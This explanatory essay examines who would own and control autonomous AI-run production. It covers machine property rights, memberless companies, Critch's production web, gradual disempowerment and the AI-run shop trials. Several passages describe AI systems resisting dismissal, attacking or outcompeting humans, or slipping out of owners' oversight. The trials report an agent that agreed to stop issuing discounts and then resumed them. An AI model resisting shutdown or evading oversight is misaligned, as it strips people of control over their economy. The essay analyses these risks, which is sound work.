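This justifies some protection for a steward, much as constitutions protect judges. To dismiss it, the ten people could require eight votes in each of two ballots held a year apart. That would stop the six from acting alone or in a moment of anger, but still let the group remove a steward that nearly everyone distrusted.

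Even a unanimous handover couldn't include the consent of people who weren't born yet. Zhou wrote his essay shortly before his daughter's birth, and he feared she might be swept up in a future that someone else designed. An expiry date on the handover would help. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about who gets what in space. If a steward's authority ended every 20 years unless people renewed it, each generation would have a say, and the decisions would return to people if they did nothing.

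An expiry date works only if someone can enforce it. Roman law limited a dictator's term to six months, but Julius Caesar, who already controlled the army, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later. Dickens expects civil liberties to survive superintelligence only if whoever controls it allows them to, and the right to dismiss a steward would be no safer. People might also need the steward too much to dismiss it. After 50 years, perhaps nobody else would know how to keep the factories supplied, unless people had kept a second system ready to take over.

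A steward's concern for people could lead it to resist dismissal. If it decided everything by its own judgment of what was good for them, and concluded that they would be worse off without it, it would have a reason to stay in charge. A handover is therefore revocable only if the steward would step down when people told it to, even if it was sure that they were making a mistake.

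## The view that machines could own property, or have no owner

A machine steward would at least decide on people's behalf. Machines could also own property and use it for their own goals, or keep producing with no owner.

### Who owns what an unattended machine makes

Today's law treats an AI system as somebody's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the system has neither rights nor duties, and that its owner may copy, change or delete it. An AI system can't own a house, and US law doesn't accept it as the inventor on a patent. So when a machine makes something with nobody watching, some person or company must own the result, and the difficulty is working out which one.

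Fagan looks for the answer in old property rules. Under the rule of accession, a new thing belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected to. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the savings. By the same rule, each new machine in the ten-person economy belongs to the owner of the machines that built it, which is why the large owner's share of the machines could grow so fast.

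Fagan tests the rule on an imaginary company, Parent, Inc., which builds a program called Orphan AI to find inventions that would link existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up a company and sells medical software based on inventions it has never reported. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns AI agents that other agents create without instructions. Fagan doubts that Orphan AI's company could lawfully exist today, but would give it to Parent even if it could.

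One reason is that when two people's contributions are mixed in one product, the law tends to favour whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but Parent made Orphan AI. Fagan admits this isn't decisive, because the philosopher David Hume thought a thing's separateness could also affect who should own it, and Orphan AI is very separate. The deciding reason is therefore that Parent will invest less in building such machines if it might lose what they produce. Fagan thinks even sharing the proceeds would weaken this incentive.

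The incentive argument is good for the first machine but weakens with each generation. Fagan would apply accession even to a program that appeared 100 years after its ancestor, if the original company still existed. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar received a century from now is worth less than a cent today. The prospect of owning a machine's distant descendants therefore hardly affects what anyone builds, though accession could still determine who owns most of the economy in 2130.

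### Machines that lose their owners

If the records showing who owns Fagan's automated newsletter disappeared, the newsletter would keep running and collecting payments. An owner might also hide on purpose. A tax-filing program with a hidden owner could avoid tax, charge less than its competitors and gradually replace them.

For machines that nobody can trace, Fagan usually favours first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. If a program sits on a company's private server, it most likely came from inside the company, so the company should own it. If it has moved to a cloud service such as Amazon's, Fagan would give it to the first person who breaks its encryption and takes control, because Amazon has done nothing to attract it and doesn't control it. If that costs more than the program is worth, or if the program is doing harm, a government or charity could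 offer a bounty.

Fagan rejects two alternatives. Making the AI a legal person that pays its own taxes wouldn't help, because it could hide its income in untraceable programs just as a human owner could. Automatic government ownership wouldn't help either, because the government would still have to capture the program and, without rivals, would have less reason to hurry.

First possession would put lost machines back to use quickly, but it's a poor way to decide who should control an economy. If 100 of the 1,000 machines lost their owner, the large owner would probably break the encryption first, because he is likely to have the most computing power. A bounty could prevent this by paying the finder 5 units and giving the machines to a public fund. Rivals would still race to capture them, so Fagan's objection to government ownership wouldn't apply. Governments would also have to relax their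 laws against hacking, as Fagan acknowledges, and thieves might then claim that any machine they had broken into was ownerless.

### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks software can already get most of the benefits of ownership in the United States. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, expects that if you asked a hundred lawyers whether a robot could buy a house, all of them would probably say no. His method, which he first described in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), uses a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC are called members, and they can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. The method works like this:

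1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and gives the company some property.
3. The person resigns, and nobody takes their place.

The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The program controls the company in practice but owns nothing itself. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* discusses, from the perspective of Swiss law, a version in which the company owns the program that runs it.

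The third step is the most doubtful. Under a model law for LLCs that many US states have used, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the 90-day limit isn't on the model law's list of terms that an operating agreement may not change, so a founder could try to write a much longer period into the agreement. New York's law seems to leave more room for this, because it gives a company without members 180 days or whatever other period its agreement provides.

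Fagan sets out this reading but regards anything beyond the 90 days as legally uncertain. Others expect courts to block such companies. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) lists their reasons: the idea is too far from legal experience, judges will fear a robot takeover, and law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects all three. But a judge could also argue that legislators allowed the gap so that a family could find a new member after the only one died, and never meant a company to run without members forever.

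The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work, and found this alarming because nobody can send a program to prison. Bayern says in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies, because founders can choose among many jurisdictions and legal forms.

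### State laws against machine ownership

Some US states are trying to rule out machine ownership in advance. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Tennessee's law, from April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In March, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

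These laws change little for now because AI systems already had no rights. Alexander and Caviola say the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. The four laws don't settle whether software may run a company, so they leave Bayern's method open. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* reports that Utah and Tennessee have separate laws that let smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) manage certain companies.

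Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–26 session, would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director or manager, or in a similar role. Whatever an AI system produced would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". In an automated steel mill those could be three different companies, and the bill doesn't specify which of them would own the steel. It also defines a person to include any entity with legal personhood, so a memberless company might qualify as the operator of its own software, unless a judge decided that the software was really its manager.

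The Ohio bill would also require owners to properly oversee any AI system that could foreseeably affect human welfare, property or public safety. If courts read this strictly, it could rule out production that nobody supervises, which would matter more than the bill's ban on AI systems owning property.

A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's objection that they permanently close the question of AI personhood is too strong. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower bans, such as on AI systems voting or having access to bank accounts. A ban on bank access might cover memberless companies, which a ban on personhood doesn't, but it could also affect ordinary firms that let software pay their bills.

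### The case for letting machines own property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, oppose the bans because they think people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property. Their argument concerns systems that have goals people don't want, can plan, and have some chance of defeating people but aren't certain to win. It doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

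Under today's law, the owner of such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, because it wastes resources on its own goals. The system therefore has reason to stop people from doing this. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the system down. The numbers represent how much each side gets, and only their relative sizes matter.

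| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve it, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the contract.

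But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, with each side getting a payoff of 3. If the two sides can keep trading, each will have more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could get by attacking. The AI needs property rights for this to work, because otherwise its owner could take the computing time back. It also needs the right to sue anyone who damages it.

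Salib and Goldstein leave out that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones, and say that including this would generally only increase the number of deals needed for trade to beat attacking. But it could mean that no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, trading forever yields only 3,000 in total, which is less than attacking would yield. The same is true if every deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The argument therefore works only if each year's trade is valuable enough compared with what an attack could seize.

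Even when trade is that valuable, peace isn't guaranteed. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people, including an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This result is encouraging, but neither side in that conflict can do without people altogether, as fully autonomous machines might.

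People would also need something to sell, and once the AI systems had bought the land and equipment they wanted, only labour would be left. The AI systems might hire people even in an economy that didn't need human work, if this freed scarce computer chips for something more valuable. If energy were scarce instead, people would use it just by staying alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail.

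### Machine owners that outgrow people

Machines that own property could also become much richer than people without breaking any law. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 machines in the ten-person economy own themselves and turn everything they make into new machines, while people consume everything the other 900 make. The self-owning group grows by 10% a year and outnumbers the people's machines after 24 years. The ten people still get 90 units a year between them, but most of the economy now serves goals that aren't theirs. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a decline like this, in which people lose much of their share of wealth and authority without violence.

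A human saver could do the same, but has to spend some income on food and will eventually die. Machines that own property might do neither, so they could save even more persistently than the large owner.

Wealth could also make the machines harder to resist. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful division that gives them more. But if the machines' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%. A peaceful deal would still be possible but would leave people with between 8% and 28%.

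Salib and Goldstein admit that rights might only delay a conflict until AI systems were strong enough to win it, so they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely. These duties would limit dangerous uses of wealth, but not how much wealth AI systems could hold. A tax that rose with wealth, as Trammell and Patel propose for human owners, could limit the amount, but if it was too high, AI systems would gain little from trade and have less reason to keep the peace.

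Guive Assadi's case for AI property depends less on human labour than Salib and Goldstein's. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that, unlike him, they envision AI systems that still want to employ people. He also says AI systems should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own shares or land. His reason, given in *The case for AI property rights*, is that AI systems with property would not want to weaken the rules that protect it, because if they took people's property, their own might be taken next.

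*On Owning Galaxies* replies that AI systems could respect one another's property under agreements that leave people out. History supports this, since European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Patel, in *Give AIs a Stake in the Future*, points out that people would start with the computing power and capital, so AI systems could grow faster by trading under human law than by building everything themselves. But this advantage would shrink every year that machines saved more than people did.

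### Robotic Commons

Production without owners might also be good for people. In Lorenzo Pieri's idea of Robotic Commons, autonomous firms that seek no profit have no shareholders to pay, so they could charge less than firms that seek profit.

Suppose an autonomous factory costs $100 million and makes a million pumps a year. Energy, materials and repairs cost $80 per pump. Investors who want a 10% return need another $10 per pump, so their factory charges $90, while a commons factory could charge $80.

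But the commons factory needs $100 million from someone who wants no return. If it borrows the money at 10%, its pumps will cost $90 too. A government or a rich donor could pay for it, but if people buy 20 million pumps a year, one factory would supply only 1 million of them, and the firms that charge $90 would sell the rest. To undercut those firms across the whole market, the commons would need 20 factories, which would cost $2 billion.

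A commons firm could raise that money itself by charging $90 and reinvesting the difference. If it grew by 10% a year, it could supply the whole market after about 32 years. It would outgrow any competitor whose owners spent part of their profits, but it would have to act like a profit-seeking firm for a generation. It would also have to buy copper, and if private owners held all the mines, they could raise the price as pumps became cheaper and keep much of the saving.

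*Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* (2026) cites Linux, Wikipedia, the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain and guifi.net, a community network in Catalonia, as evidence that commons already work at scale. Linux and Wikipedia show that people can create valuable things without selling them, but software and articles, unlike pumps, cost almost nothing to copy. Mondragon makes physical goods, but its workers own the businesses. The best precedent is guifi.net, which runs cables and antennas, although people still have to pay for the equipment and maintain it.

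If a commons firm did find the money, someone would still have to set its aims. A factory that sells below the market price will have more buyers than pumps, so it must choose which buyers to supply. *Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* proposes abolishing money and letting everyone request what they need from the robotic commons, limited only by ecological sustainability. If the ten people requested 130 units and the machines could make only 100, someone or something would have to refuse 30.

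The founders could write their priorities into the software, but whoever could update it would decide anything the founders hadn't foreseen, and would effectively be the owner in Hart's sense. If nobody could update it, the factory might keep making pumps for a town after everyone had left. Under Fagan's rules, a factory that really had no owner would return to its founders or go to the first person who captured it.

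Charities already work without owners. Their trustees can respond when needs change, and courts can remove those who abuse their position. Robotic Commons could have trustees too, and the people who relied on the machines could elect them. But the commons would then be a form of public control and would need people who understood the machines well enough to direct them.

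## Can people keep control of production they do not run?

Trustees who couldn't understand the machines would still hold title to them, but might have little control over them. Shareholders, public funds and citizens with a few machines each could end up in the same position. People who trust private or public ownership expect it to give owners a lasting say over what the machines do. Others expect owners to keep title but lose that say, even if everyone obeys the law and nobody chooses to hand control to AI.

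### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but people with other purposes shape what it does. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

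The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each change makes the company more profitable. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm comes to own the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If the same thing happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated firms that sell to one another. The economy keeps building mines, roads and factories, but people have almost no connection with it.

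Alexander also gives a version with only two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep trading and expanding whether or not any person wanted more steel.

He doubted that this would happen on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to people, so every company should serve somebody unless a loop forms by accident. People also put up the original money, which should make them the "stockholders of last resort". He still worried about drift. If 100 layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine may do something nobody asked for.

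How far production drifts from what people wanted depends on whether anything corrects the errors. If each layer passes on 99% of what people wanted and the errors accumulate, about 37% is left after 100 layers. At 99.9% per layer, about 90% is left. A customer who refuses bad steel can correct an error before it spreads, so even a long chain can produce what people wanted. Alexander didn't expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too abruptly for one to develop first.

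### The property-rights reply

The economist Robert Murphy answered within a month, in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016). He argues that robots can't make endless copies of themselves without permission if people own the iron ore. Every firm, including one run by an algorithm, must also earn more than it spends, and Murphy traces those earnings back to what customers value. People pay for wine because they enjoy it, so bottlers pay for grapes, and land that can grow grapes becomes expensive. If people dislike the idea of robots filling the solar system, Murphy would assign property rights in space too.

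Murphy also says the steel loop would violate the laws of thermodynamics, because some material is always lost. But the mine keeps supplying new ore and the robots could use new energy, so his argument about ownership is much stronger. A loop of automated companies can't start by taking what it needs, at least while courts and police do their jobs.

But Murphy's test doesn't require the customers to be human. He prefers "customers" to "consumers" because charities and churches buy things too, and a program with a bank account could also be a customer. Machines trading with one another could all pass the profit-and-loss test. Murphy adds that machines would control only resources they had acquired by selling goods and services to the original human owners. That explains how machines could acquire resources lawfully, but it doesn't limit how much they could acquire.

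The reply is stronger when people still own every company, directly or through other companies. Each chain of ownership then ends with somebody who can sell the shares, sue the managers or stop the machines. Whether that is enough to keep control depends on what the owners can see and what happens to those who intervene.

### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how owners could lose control while they still had boards and shares. His story, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, goes roughly like this:

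1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their own work.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so the others automate more and more.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.
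4. Banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors with little to examine.
5. People receive plenty of cheap goods, but board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
6. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

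Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries relax the rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Both versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Fixing or shutting down one company likewise wouldn't change where the economy was heading.

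The last step, in which companies use up the oxygen, is the hardest to believe. If the machines do what shareholders want, and shareholders want to live, it's unclear why any company would do this. A loyal AI chief executive could at least warn its board.

The boards might have told the AI executive not to wait for them, though. Suppose one company's AI executive consults its board every week and a rival's doesn't. The board sees that the meetings are slowing the company down and cancels them. The executive may warn that it will now follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board may accept that to stay in business. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none wants to do it alone. On this account, owners gradually lose control because they can't agree to slow down together, and a law that bound all of them could prevent this. Such a law would be hard to keep if countries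 were competing too, as they are in Critch's version.

### Whether competition would remove the owners

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes the argument about competition further and concludes that even the richest owners wouldn't be safe. The thought experiment assumes very advanced technology and almost no political limits on markets. Companies grow by reinvesting what they keep, which is, in simplified form,

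retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

A company that pays its owners nothing keeps more of its profits and grows faster, so Pueyo expects companies with no effective owner, or owned only by other companies, to drive out the rest.

The size of this advantage depends on how much the owners take. Suppose two companies start out equal and each earns 10% a year on its machines. One reinvests everything, while the other gives its owners part of its output.

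| Share of output paid to owners | Size of the ownerless company after 25 years, relative to the other | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 105 times |

Owners who took 1% would barely fall behind in a century, and 1% could be plenty in a very rich economy. So competition doesn't have to eliminate companies that serve people. Ownerless companies would also need someone to give them their first machines, and Robotic Commons faces the same difficulty.

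Human supervision could slow a company's growth more than paying dividends would. If human review halved a company's growth, as in the earlier example of two owners, the company would fall behind as fast as one that paid out half its output. Nobody knows how much supervision would slow growth in autonomous production, and much of the disagreement about control depends on the answer.

### Gradual disempowerment

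In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend Alexander and Critch's argument about firms to governments and culture. They say these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without people. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Most of the US economy consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been around 60% for over a century.

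If machines replaced the workers, people would lose their wages and also the checks that workers make on production. An engineer can refuse to approve a dangerous bridge, and a clerk can notice that the accounts don't add up. Owners benefit from thousands of such checks without having to order them. Autonomous production would remove them all, and owners would have to build substitutes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would make it harder for people to keep control. Companies with strict human oversight would lose business to those without it. Employers must follow many rules about human workers but few about AI. People who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, so the change speeds up before the machines are ready. This last pressure could do the most lasting damage to control. After 40 years, a board might still have the right to dismiss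 its machines but know nobody who could judge or take over their work.

Loss of control in one area would also spread to others. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

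They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the ten-person economy grows from 100 units to 10,000, and the ten people receive 200. They are twice as rich but direct only 2% of production, which is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because incomes would be rising the whole time.

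Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include the reactions that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow things down. People interpret what is happening and organise against it. They may also react to something before it happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, and thinks it could come before the technology does.

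This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the default. Politicians were already campaigning for human control in November 2026, long before anyone had built an autonomous economy. But people resist most readily when they can see a harm, and relative disempowerment might look like prosperity. Resistance also becomes harder over time. In Critch's version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, and the governments find they would have to fight both the companies and everyone who depends on them.

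### Owners who cannot judge the work

The large owner in the ten-person economy receives 70 units a year, consumes 10 and turns 60 into new machines. The owner can easily check the 10 units by counting the loaves and tasting the bread, but may not know whether the 60 units of machines are useful, or whether better management could have produced 75. So an owner who reinvests most of the output can verify only a small part of it.

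Selling shares wouldn't help much if the buyers knew no more than the sellers. Owners can learn about bad management from a falling share price, but only if some investors can recognise bad management, and by then most investors might rely on AI advice. Suing requires evidence of harm, and the machines would keep the records. Critch adds that the main test in American competition law is whether consumers are better off, so companies that sold excellent products cheaply would be hard to sue.

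Giving citizens stop switches is attractive because stopping the machines takes less understanding than running them. But an owner still has to know when stopping is worthwhile. Similarly, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open is of little use to an owner who doesn't notice that there is anything to decide.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI work will be too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee, but random checks may make speed and size less of a problem than they seem. Suppose a company's machines make a million decisions a day, one in 1,000 is bad, and a single inspector checks 100 at random each day. The chance that the inspector finds at least one bad decision is about 10% on the first day and 95% within 30 days.

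This works only if the inspector recognises a bad decision, and it would probably miss a single disastrous one. Patients have a similar problem judging surgeons, so they rely on other surgeons, survival rates and the courts. Owners of machines could likewise use other machines as inspectors. That would help if the inspectors made different mistakes from the managers, but trials of AI-run shops give some reason to doubt that they would.

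### Trials of AI-run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the AI to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. The AI passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, the AI said it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

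That relapse matters more for control than the losses do, because the AI understood the criticism, agreed with it and then didn't keep to its new plan.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says discounts fell by about 80% and weeks with losses largely disappeared. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive. The shop benefited more from a simple procedure that required the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything.

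People still had to step in. During a vote on the AI chief executive's name, an employee persuaded the shopkeeper to accept votes that nobody had verified. The shopkeeper then announced that a human colleague had won the job of chief executive, and the people running the trial had to give it back to the AI.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent above other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and no humans make decisions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these businesses, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Its AI manager, Luna, received $100,000, a company card and a shop with a three-year lease. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a reporter's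 account of a shop with no customers.

The dismissal shows how much people still decided. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy, which would probably have stayed forgotten otherwise, and to consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

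An AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged the electricity, found permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. But within about a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up, and taken in $5,700. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it couldn't remember earlier orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

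*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November Mona was selling fewer than ten items or orders on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. The baristas had started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases. They noticed the eggs because they worked in the kitchen, and an autonomous business would lose that check.

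### Teams of similar agents

A shop is also much simpler than an economy, in which many companies' AI systems would work together. Even in Anthropic's second trial, the second agent wasn't a reliable check on the first. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither the shopkeeper agent nor the chief executive agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, drifting from business into "eternal transcendence".

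A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's. Firmer instructions fixed some of the chief executive's faults, including the late-night chats. Three agents in an office shop are weak evidence about AI teams in general, but they suggest that dividing work between AIs may be easier than getting one to supervise another.

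After the first trial, Anthropic warned that if AI agents managed much of the economy, odd failures could have cascading effects, especially if agents built on similar models failed for similar reasons. Such shared failures would weaken the best protection against drift in a long chain of companies, which is that customers refuse bad goods. A customer whose AI had the same blind spot as the steelmaker's would not catch the bad steel.

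### Control inside the companies that build AI

The shops used models that their owners could easily overrule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that this may not be true of the strongest systems. More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

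Outsiders can't check what the sources have seen, so the report is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models can do. If those fears are justified, owning a system may not be enough to control it, which undermines the first step of the property-rights reply. Anthropic and OpenAI own these systems, employ many of the people who understand them best and can examine them closely. An ordinary shareholder in an automated steel mill would have neither that expertise nor that access.

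The companies can still exercise control by holding back a model that might earn them a great deal of money. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and a company would find it harder to hold one back if a rival released something similar.

### From a shop to an economy

The shop trials can show whether an AI follows instructions over several months, whether an AI supervisor catches another's mistakes, and how often people have to rescue a business that is meant to run itself. So far the results are poor on all three. But the managers were older models, and much stronger ones have come out since, so their mistakes with eggs and gloves are weak evidence of what machines could do in ten years.

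The trials can't show how competition would affect oversight. Andon Labs keeps its shops open to study them, so an unprofitable shop can survive and nobody gains by supervising it less. Its researchers also understand the systems and want to find faults. Most owners would have less time and knowledge, and more reason to leave a profitable manager alone.

The shops' failures also differ from the ones Alexander and Critch fear. Mona wastes money, which gives its owners a strong reason to intervene. In the production web, the machines make plenty of money and the owners stop asking questions. Better AI managers would waste money less often, but they could make owners more likely to stop asking questions. A profitable AI-run café would therefore be weak evidence that people could control an automated economy.

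### Observations that would settle the question

Owners could test their control directly. The owner of a highly automated steel mill could order a switch from ship plate to beams for a hospital, without warning, and record how long the change took and any problems it caused. If the owner repeated the test every year as the mill's staff shrank, and the switch went just as well with no staff at all, that would support the property-rights reply. If owners abandoned the tests because their competitors didn't run them, that would support Critch's view.

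Auditors could also plant 100 wasteful or harmful decisions in a company's records and count how many the owners found, first alone, then with an AI inspector built on the same model as the AI manager, and then with one from a different developer. Some of these faults should be too subtle for a person to recognise unaided, because those matter most in this dispute.

Economists could measure how much human review slows growth by comparing similar companies with more and less of it. If review slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the difference would hardly matter for a century, but if it slowed growth by five points, unsupervised companies would be far ahead within a generation. It would then matter whether a country that required review kept the rule while its neighbours grew faster.

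Another sign of control would be whether owners could still turn their wealth into things they wanted. Rapid growth in the number of machines wouldn't prove that people had lost control, because the large owner may prefer machines to bread. But suppose that after 20 years this owner asked for food and medicine instead of more machines. If the factories switched within a few months, the owner's title would still give some control over production. If the factories could make only parts for other factories, the owner would have lost much of that control years earlier but had no reason to notice until then.

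## Would people's claims last if their labour were not needed?

Even an owner who could still direct the factories would need other people to respect that ownership. Someone living on a basic income would need the government to keep paying it, and a patient would need the state to keep funding the hospital. Today, most people with claims like these also work at some point in their lives, pay taxes and could go on strike. If production were autonomous, they might still have the claims but no longer work, pay taxes or be able to strike.

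### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that builds a good school later collects more tax from its pupils. A technology company gives its engineers free meals because they might otherwise join a competitor. If machines did all the work, the company would have no engineers to please, and the school would bring in no extra tax, so more machines would be a better investment than more schools.

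The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have poor and powerless citizens. A government that gets its money from these resources has little financial reason to educate its people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

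Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work. A ruler who relies on machines may not have that reason, because machines can keep building more machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states still need people to staff their security forces, and that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, which machines might not do.

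Rulers don't always give rights to the people whose work they need, so being needed is a weaker protection than this argument assumes. Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on slaves and gave them no rights. In Qatar today, more than nine in ten workers are foreigners, but most state benefits go to the small minority who are citizens. Labour protects people when they can withhold it without being punished. Autonomous production would still remove that power, but people might find something else to withhold.

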